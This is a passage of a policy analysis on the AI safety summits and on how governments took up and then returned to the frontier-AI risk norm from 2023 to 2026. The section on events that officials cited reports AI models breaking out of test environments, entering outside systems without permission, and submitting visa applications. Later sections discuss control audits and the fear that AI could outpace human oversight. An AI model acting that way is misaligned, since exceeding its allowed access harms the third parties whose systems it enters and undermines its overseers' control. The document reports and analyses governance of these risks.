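The Americans had less to object to in New Delhi. In Paris they reportedly disliked references to multilateral bodies, inclusivity and the environment, and LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) specifically mentioned the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". The New Delhi text uses neither adjective, does not mention the United Nations, and promises to respect "national sovereignty". DGA Group points out that "inclusivity" is missing although it was a central theme of Prime Minister Modi's address. The text addresses the environment mainly by calling for energy-efficient systems, which suits a government worried about its electricity supply. MeriTalk found that the declaration's emphasis on voluntary measures and innovation matched the Trump administration's positions.

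The United States also wanted something from India, which is a huge market for American AI. On the day of Kratsios's speech, the two governments signed a separate declaration promising an "unapologetically friendly" approach to the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. Brookings is more hopeful, suggesting that the American signature on the summit declaration may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, but the text is so mild that signing it is weak evidence of that.

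The British signature is harder to reconcile with what ministers had said a year earlier, when they called the Paris statement too weak on global governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration has even less on governance, and it improves only slightly on security, with a clause on "potential security aspects". If those objections had been decisive, Britain would probably have refused again.

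Britain most likely signed because doing so no longer meant breaking with the United States. Its emphasis had also shifted. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) presented the summit as a chance to promote growth, jobs and better public services. Britain had not abandoned the subject of risk, since its AI minister had promised that the new *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) would feature in New Delhi, where Bengio presented it. But Britain's decision to sign there weakens the generous view that it had refused to sign in Paris because it was holding out for the Bletchley agenda.

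China's endorsement needs less explanation because it had also signed in Paris. Its delegation was so small that Perrigo called the country "all but absent". The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, and India and China are strategic rivals. DGA Group concluded that the two countries whose companies lead frontier development were now both out of step with the summits' original purpose.

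### Company promises and side rooms

On 19 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen companies had signed. The names given by The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had also signed the Seoul commitments, and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. The companies made two voluntary promises:

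1. They would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
2. They would strengthen the testing of their systems in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the second promise the first of its kind. The promise's stated aim, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, is to ensure the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", which is mostly a matter of whether the product works. The promise could also help with catastrophic risk, because a safeguard that stops a request for weapons advice in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili.

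The companies did not renew their Seoul promises on risk thresholds or report on them in these commitments. Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped its earlier commitment to pause, took effect five days after the announcement. Ravindran said that his side had kept the requirements "lightweight" and that two companies he did not name still declined to sign. He defended the first promise as a safety measure, arguing that governments cannot manage what they have not measured, and he counts worker displacement as a safety issue. That is a legitimate use of the word "safety", but very different from what it meant at Bletchley.

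Ravindran also rejects the view that the summit neglected safety. He estimates that more than 60% of its events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Because that figure includes access and collaboration, it is a poor measure of attention to safety and doesn't measure attention to frontier risk at all. DGA Group reports that participants talked a great deal about weapons, cyber operations and loss of control at side events, but that political and industry leaders said little about them in public. CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a closed-door briefing on frontier dangers held by AI Safety Connect, a group that arranges international discussions of AI risk.

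Some warnings did reach the main stage. Perrigo reports that Sam Altman told the audience the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence", and that Demis Hassabis expected AI with general human-level ability within five years. The hall was more than half empty because security staff had restricted entry at short notice. The declaration contained nothing like either forecast, and its security section had been fixed for over a week.

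### Was wider participation itself progress?

Singh and colleagues argue that New Delhi established development as a legitimate organising principle for global cooperation on AI, where it had previously come second to safety, and that later hosts will find this hard to reverse. Even some safety specialists agreed that the earlier meetings had been too exclusive. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the field had not done a good job of bringing in the Global South, "which is a flaw". More than 60 of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text had never signed the Bletchley Declaration.

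An unnamed expert on international governance cited by Transformer thought the most important thing about the summit was that it took place, because this kept the series going. If governments one day need to respond to an AI disaster, they would then have a forum ready, and officials from many more countries would know one another. Switzerland has agreed to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

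The main objection is that a large meeting cannot easily do what a small one can. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School asked Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country "in the opposite space of AI development". She and her colleagues suggest that a core group of leading AI nations take a more active part in shaping the summits and decide whom to add, while a broader track deals with public benefits. This would probably make it easier to talk frankly about dangerous models, but it would also restore the arrangement that India and others had complained about, in which a few rich countries decide on risks that everyone shares.

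The hosts could have widened participation and still kept one paragraph on frontier models in the declaration, though they might have lost the American signature. Even the Paris hosts had kept a sentence about Bletchley and Seoul. It is also unclear whether developing countries gained much from the omission. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that solidarity and social impact had never been central to the summits and were now fully sidelined, even with a host from the Global South.

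By June, Ravindran himself was describing frontier risk as a problem for India. Models had begun to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own, which he said people had not expected, and the companies that built the most capable ones were restricting access. India needed such models to find the weaknesses in its software before attackers did. He thought India might have to use its large market as leverage, and that access was now a matter for governments to negotiate with each other rather than with companies.

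## Catastrophic risk returns to government agendas, September 2025 to December 2026

While the summits turned to growth and access, campaigners went back to governments with more far-reaching demands about the most dangerous AI systems than they had made in 2023. Governments did little at first. They began to act in the spring of 2026, after new models had become good at breaking into computer systems, but did so almost entirely outside the summit series.

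### Tougher demands, and from closer to the companies

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines, announced the appeal at the UN. Unlike the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul, these red lines would be set by governments and would apply to every developer.

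A month later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of March 2023, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories wanted a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. A ban would require government action from the start, unlike the pause proposed in 2023.

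Both appeals therefore describe a duty of states more precisely than anything governments had signed. Neither succeeded. The New Delhi declaration, issued five months after the red-lines appeal, set no limits on AI, and as of early December 2026 governments still had not agreed on red lines.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They were worried about AI systems taking over the work of building their successors, and asked it to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that process. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter.

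The company heads had obvious interests at stake. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A slowdown enforced by governments would also hold back Anthropic's rivals. But Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone that February, arguing that one company's restraint achieves little, and if that is right, only a rule for everyone could work. In November Amodei proposed letting governments block risky training runs, though he still opposed a general pause.

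Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister in Britain, wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for "a new multi-national treaty" on the safe development of superintelligence. In the letter, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, he described a debate that ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" and concluded that "either way, governments must now step in". The Cabinet Office replied that Britain already had the best-funded AI security institute in the world.

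### The events officials cited

When officials explained why they were acting, they mostly pointed to things that AI models had done.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but gave access only to a small group of partners, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that its attacks improved as it received more computing power. The institute noted that it ran the tests under controlled conditions and gave the model explicit instructions and access. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*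 reports that two ministers then wrote to businesses across the country, asking them to make cybersecurity a "board-level priority".

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had gone beyond their permitted limits during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. One of OpenAI's incidents involved a breach at Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models and data. A UK parliamentary committee asked ministers what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

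American officials used such incidents to justify demands on companies. In October the first case before Trump's new AI task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, told MPs in November that AI had probably helped attackers who forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Investigators had not finished, and his office cited only the speed and nature of the attack as evidence of AI's role. Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

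These events changed the argument even though none was a catastrophe, because in 2023 governments had mostly had to cite what future models might do. Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to do better when the chain from cause to harm is short, and the chain from a hacking model to a stolen password is very short. The evidence was strongest for cyberattacks, but it also included small failures of control, which most officials in 2023 had known only as a theory. Biological weapons appear in several of the texts that followed but hardly at all in officials' accounts of what had alarmed them. The prominence of cyberattacks made it easy to treat frontier risk as a branch of cybersecurity, and the United States was the first to do so.

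### The American order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May, in front of technology executives, but cancelled the event because he disliked parts of the text. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised version without a ceremony.

The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review of frontier models. It works like this:

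1. Officials run a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
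4. The developer and the government together choose partners for early access, so that those who run critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

The process is entirely voluntary for developers, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found that the rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry had pushed for 14. On the day of the signing, the White House said online that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

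The order gives the state duties only to its own country. Agencies had to strengthen their own defences within 30 days and form a clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software flaws. The order imposes no duties on companies and does not call for sharing findings with other governments. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that helps people make pathogens but is poor at hacking would fall outside it.

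Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the policy but accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He is only partly right, because Trump's order is much narrower than Biden's, which also covered weapons and loss of control, and companies can choose whether to take part. Trump's order goes further in one respect, since companies that take part hand over the model itself, whereas Biden's order let the government require only information about it.

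The order is less clear about what officials would do with a model once they had it. As Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, it does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, while the standards agency that houses America's AI testing centre is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new arrangement would connect with the centre's own agreements with developers.

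The companies welcomed the order. O'Brien quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who called it a step in the right direction but objected to the NSA director's wide discretion. Londoño warned that the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting with, and named Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Later that month, export controls cut off Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which showed that Washington could stop a model without the licensing power it had just disclaimed. Allies worried most about supply. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

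In early August, the White House went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

### The accord of 29 September

By autumn, the models' escapes from test environments had made a purely cyber-defensive policy look incomplete. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order Trump signed the same day that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language. Despite its name, the accord is therefore about frontier models in general, not specifically the superintelligence that campaigners had wanted to ban a year earlier.

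Mascellino sets out the four layers of control and audit that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- **Controls:** the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- **Internal checks:** a separate team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
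- **External audit:** an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- **Board oversight:** an independent committee of directors receives reports from everyone involved and sees that problems are put right.

These duties fall on companies, which accepted them voluntarily. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, but the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that on the day, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was satisfied that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

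As Mascellino describes it, the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on the most important point, because its four layers contain neither a risk threshold nor a promise to stop, and the Seoul text had both. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in Seoul, are not among the six. The accord is stronger on checking, because it requires an outsider to examine each company's work, while the Seoul commitments let companies assess their own. But the outsider reports to the board, and neither the government nor the public has a right to see the findings.

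The accord's subject matter is more surprising. In 2025 the commerce secretary had left loss of control off the list of risks for the American testing centre. Now an American president had put his name to a text about whether models behave as intended and whether they break into systems on their own. He accepted that these risks needed managing, though he treated that as a job for companies.

Trump then formed a task force to follow up, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The adoption of its charter on 15 October began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers.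 The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", which are close to the three dangers governments had named at Bletchley. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches and other incidents.

Here the American government accepted part of the norm, the duty to investigate, but it was more reluctant to act on what it found. The task force's leaders told companies that late notification and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". However, their first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so they had little except publicity and presidential displeasure to back up the threat.

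### Deadlines for the companies

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and the White House published some, now listing SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them as follows:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
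- By 31 January 2027, it will adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls. It will also aim to have a committee of independent directors meet to check that it is complying.

The dates make the accord much easier to check, since in January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, but they do not make it binding. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, the companies write the "minimum" standards themselves, and the board meeting is only an aim. About a third of the original Seoul signatories missed a deadline that was nine months away. The companies in this accord had four weeks, but their task was smaller and there were only six of them, all subject to an administration that had shown it could keep a model off the market.

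Among the officials at the December meeting was Michael Kratsios, who had criticised safety-focused policies in New Delhi ten months earlier.

### What Washington asked of other governments

Abroad, the administration's message had changed much less. The United States chaired the G20, the group of large economies, in 2026. The G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September produced the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). Those who join the three-paragraph compact promise to invest "on a voluntary basis" in training and reskilling workers for an economy that uses AI. The published text has a blank for the name of the party making the pledge, and parts of it, such as a wish to expand hiring, suit an employer better than a government.

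The compact does not address frontier models, weapons or control. It uses the word "risk" only once, in the phrase "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to AI deployment". It states no duty for states or companies regarding catastrophic risk, and its pledge on jobs is voluntary and specifies no amounts. Four weeks later, the same government was asking companies for four layers of control.

The compact was consistent with the rest of American foreign policy on AI. In June the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement at the Pax Silica summit in Washington that favoured a pro-growth approach to AI. Shortly after the September accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). By the end of 2026 the American government accepted that somebody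 had to manage dangerous models, but not that governments had to do it together, which is the part of the norm that other countries depend on.

### Britain: the institute's warning

In Britain, the pressure came from inside the government. On 29 November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of UK AISI, sent the prime minister a four-page letter about AI systems that build other AI systems. The prime minister asked them to publish it the next day.

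The letter mainly concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human involvement. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the directors thought full recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement that "current safety techniques have significant limitations".

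*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a blunter passage, in which the directors write that there are "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers want. As a sign of how far automation had gone, they reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares. That figure measures how much computing the agents consumed and what the company thinks it is worth, but not how much of the research they could have done alone.

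The letter is a technical warning and creates no duty for anyone, but it matters for the norm because of who sent it. In 2023 the people pressing ministers to worry about loss of control were academics, campaigners and company heads. This warning came from civil servants, in a body that ministers had set up to avoid being surprised, and their uncertainty about the forecast probably made them more persuasive. Finnemore and Sikkink expect officials' professional values to carry a norm forward once outside campaigners have promoted it, and the letter was the clearest example of this so far.

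### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

Burnham used the letter on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He said nations must "urgently come together" behind it. He was describing a duty of states, and no head of a major government since Sunak had said so plainly that humans must keep control of AI. He also told the committee that he did not want to be alarmist and that the picture was not "all doom".

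Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed four guardrails for it, and they differ in whom they would bind:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is the guardrail closest to loss of control, but it describes a result and gives nobody the job of achieving it. As it stands, it is a hope.
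2. Governments and the public are told about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents. This is a duty of companies.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. This is also a duty of companies, who would have to let the experts in. It would become a duty of states if governments promised to require it, and Burnham has not yet said whether they should.
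4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors". The last part could become a duty on states to prevent misuse, but most of it is a hope.

The guardrails on reporting and outside checks resemble what the six American companies had already accepted. Under the accord the results go to the board, whereas under Burnham's plan governments and the public would also learn about the risks. The similarity may make agreement with Washington easier, because Britain would be asking for somewhat more of something the White House already wants. However, none of the four guardrails sets a point at which a developer must stop.

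Britain's own measures show the same reluctance to compel developers. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and his office cited another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would make providers of essential services, data centres and IT contractors report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that fail to comply. These legal duties fall on the organisations that might be attacked. Burnham asked the companies that build the models for transparency and responsibility, and offered them the institute's help with testing.

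Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could matter a great deal to those outside the network of institutes. G20 leaders would then consider the compact during 2027 and hold their summit that November. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. The timetable is the plan's most obvious weakness, since the same statement describes a "dangerous tipping point" that may be near.

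The G20 is otherwise a sensible choice. Its members include the United States, China, India and the EU, so the two critical states would both take part without Britain having to defend inviting China, as Sunak had to. It is also small enough for serious negotiation. But the G20 works by consensus, which gives any member the kind of veto that Bloomfield's antipreneurs rely on. In 2026, two of its most powerful members were also building rival groups. Britain was trying to revive the subject of the first AI summit outside the summit series, and the announcement from Burnham's office mentioned neither Bletchley nor the next summit.

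### The UN dialogue and the US–China divide

The widest discussion was the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and open to all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes, alongside AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to letting AI write software without checking it. He asked for a global system of governance and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

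Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. These priorities are some of the best evidence on how widely governments outside the leading countries share the norm, because nobody had drafted a text for them to sign. They suggest that the summits' shift towards access reflected more than the preferences of the French and Indian hosts, although a government can rank safety second and still want it.

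A new scientific panel provided the factual basis for the dialogue. Its 40 members come from all regions, and its chairs, Bengio and Ressa, had both supported the red-lines appeal the previous autumn. Its first report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel also described a dilemma that had troubled policymakers since 2023: they need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. The report makes no recommendations because the chairs thought policy advice would politicise the panel's work, so governments were again left to define the duty to act.

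The Geneva meeting produced no such definition. People who discussed it at a Brookings event later in July were fairly positive, particularly about the role of developing countries, but some found the meeting abstract. For the norm, the dialogue produced a hope and a forum in which to repeat it, but that forum is fragile because the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

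The United States took part without enthusiasm. It sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's representative argued for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

China was focusing on its own organisation. At a conference in Shanghai later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in 2025. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI and close the "intelligence gap", rather than as an exclusive club. An action plan released at the conference lists "security governance" among eight areas of cooperation, but most of what China offered concerned development. Participants at the Brookings event noted that no Western country and few African ones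 had signed, and some thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments.

The United States and China were competing for partners, mainly by offering technology. They had come to disagree about where to discuss AI, and Trump's refusal in October closed off the most direct route to a shared rule. These two countries matter most because, by the UN panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

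China's view of catastrophic risk itself is harder to determine. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at the event saw categories from the international scientific reports, such as misuse and malfunction, appearing in Chinese AI law. The experts disagreed about whether officials in Beijing would take catastrophic danger seriously only after clear evidence of human-level AI, or had already begun to change their minds because of the American models and measures of 2026. If the more hopeful view is right, China may be building parts of the norm into domestic law while declining to pursue it with the United States.

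Smaller Western meetings did not fill the gap. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies and talked about infrastructure, supply chains and sharing information on incidents. Their main agreement on AI was about protecting children online.

### The summit in Geneva

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland announced the plans in August 2026, after Mythos and the American order but before the September accord. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and "fostering trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

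The description includes safety again, after the New Delhi declaration dropped it. But the word now applies to how people use AI, which is closer to the French view of 2025 than to the Bletchley concern with the models themselves. The announcement does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risk, and so far it expresses only a hope, without stating any duty for governments or companies.

The Swiss have left room to change this, describing the framework as open to new developments. They have put Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who ran CERN until 2025, in charge of shaping the summit. They plan a series of preparatory events before June where governments, companies and researchers can propose topics. A government that wanted a session on loss of control would have to ask for one there.

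## Reversal, dormancy or shallow adoption: the cases compared

Governments signed a text at every summit, and more than three times as many countries signed the last text as the first. The table counts only countries, not the European Union or other organisations. For Seoul, it shows the ministers' statement because only ten countries signed the leaders' declaration.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
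|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 89 |
| Share of 193 UN members | 14.5% | 14.0% | 29.5% | 46.1% |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Britain | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Catastrophic harm named? | Yes | No, but "severe risks" from weapons and from models that evade oversight | No | No |
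| Frontier AI named? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What governments promise on risk | To identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act" on them | To try to identify danger thresholds before Paris; they also recognise a role in managing frontier risks | To keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | Nothing; they recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures |

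The Paris percentage excludes the Vatican, which is not a UN member. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text in October 2024, and including it would raise the Bletchley total to 29 countries, or 15%. The New Delhi column counts endorsements up to 24 February 2026. Colombia endorsed later, and including it would raise the total to 90.

### More signatures, less content

A less demanding text is easier to sign, and the later hosts invited many more governments, so the number of signatories is poor evidence of support for the norm. Following the same countries from one text to the next is more useful. Eighteen countries signed all four texts: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, Britain and China each signed only three.

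Of the 28 countries that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" at Bletchley, 26 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not address such harm. They could do so without retracting their earlier warning. For most of them, the host's choice of subject probably mattered more than any change of mind at home.

The Seoul ministers dropped the word "catastrophic" but kept the substance, so tracking the word alone would date the norm's decline too early. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) also linked frontier AI risks to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. Percy and Sandholtz argue that norms survive because they belong to a larger structure of related norms. At Seoul,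 governments began to connect the frontier AI norm to much older rules, but the signatories in Paris and New Delhi did not repeat the connection.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on engineering vocabulary, points out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A Chinese official could therefore read the New Delhi section on "Secure and Trusted AI" without noticing that "safety" had gone. This is a reason not to infer much from the change of English word alone, but translation does not explain why the declaration also omits frontier models and weapons.

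The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, offers a better test than vocabulary. Some non-binding texts prepare the way for binding rules, while others take their place. To tell which is which, Floridi looks for four features:

- a review mechanism or an expiry date;
- a stated aim of leading to a binding instrument, with a timetable;
- specific tasks for identifiable actors;
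- some monitoring or reporting, however slight.

Floridi concludes that all the summit texts mostly take the place of binding rules. This is clearly right for New Delhi, nearly right for Paris, and a little harsh on the Seoul ministers, who set themselves a task and a deadline. They had nothing to show on thresholds when the deadline came, but because they had set one, outsiders could see that they had missed it.

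### What each reading predicts

The three readings lead to different expectations about whether governments openly reject the norm, what happens to the institutions that serve it, whether a rival norm replaces it, and how fast the original norm returns after new evidence of danger.

- Reversal: former supporters say the duty is wrong, close the bodies that served it or give them other work, and promote a rival standard. They react slowly to new evidence or explain it away, because acting on it would mean going back on what they had said.
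- Dormancy: nobody rejects the duty, and the institutions carry on with much the same work. Other subjects fill the agenda without contradicting the old one. Governments react quickly to new evidence, because they already have staff, tests and a vocabulary.
- Shallow adoption: nobody rejects the duty, because it never cost much. Few countries build institutions for it. Governments sign whatever the next host proposes, and new evidence leads to more statements but few obligations.

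Open rejection of the norm best distinguishes reversal from dormancy and shallow adoption, and institutions best distinguish dormancy from shallow adoption. The speed of governments' reactions in 2026 is harder to use, because a government that felt no duty to anyone abroad would still protect its own banks from hackers. A quick reaction therefore supports dormancy only if governments returned to something like what they had accepted in 2023, which covered weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, and cooperation with other states as well as action at home.

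### The United States

In New Delhi, Kratsios came closer to openly rejecting the norm than any other representative of a state that had once promoted it, but what he rejected was global governance. Neither he nor Vance denied that a government should protect its people from catastrophe. On this first point, the prediction of reversal holds for the duty to cooperate but not for the duty to manage the risk at home.

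The American case fits neither reversal nor dormancy well. Trump revoked the reporting duties for developers on his first day in office, which a government that had merely stopped talking about the norm would have had no reason to do. But the duties were part of a much longer order that he opposed for other reasons. The testing centre survived under a different name, with a small budget, and had published no research by late 2026. It still tests whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, work that a government intent on reversal would have had no reason to continue.

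The strongest evidence for reversal is the adoption of a rival norm. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes the country as in a race for "global dominance", and agencies were carrying the plan out. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that they had made progress on most of its 103 recommendations. A norm must also tell other states how to behave, and American officials did this abroad by urging governments to regulate AI locally, avoid precaution and build on American technology. In New Delhi they backed this with a new Tech Corps and a scheme to bring companies from partner countries into the "American AI stack", according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, a Washington think tank. In June 2026, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring growth, which gave the rival norm some international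 support.

The speed with which the Trump administration returned to safety work is evidence against reversal. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Trump signed his order on 2 June. The order covered only cyber capabilities, which any government might worry about out of self-interest. But the September accord added biological and chemical risks and whether models behave as intended, and the October task force commissioned work on "model control". Within six months of Mythos, an administration that had mocked safety was working on all the main dangers in the Bletchley text. It had not returned to cooperation, since Trump ruled out working with China on AI safety that autumn.

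The American case therefore looks like reversal on cooperation and dormancy on domestic risk, followed by a revival that leaves most of the work to companies. But it is hard to call any of this a reversal, because Biden's officials had supported the norm and Trump's never had, so hardly anyone changed their mind. The Biden administration took the 2023 commitment seriously, but the country adopted it only shallowly, because it rested on an executive order that the next president could revoke.

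### Britain

Britain is the closest match to dormancy. No British government rejected the norm, and the institute gained money, staff and models to test. But even "dormancy" overstates how far the norm faded, because ministers and officials still treated loss of control as a serious danger at home. Britain went quiet mostly in its diplomacy. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, looked forward to trust, adoption and prosperity but named none of the dangers the report covers.

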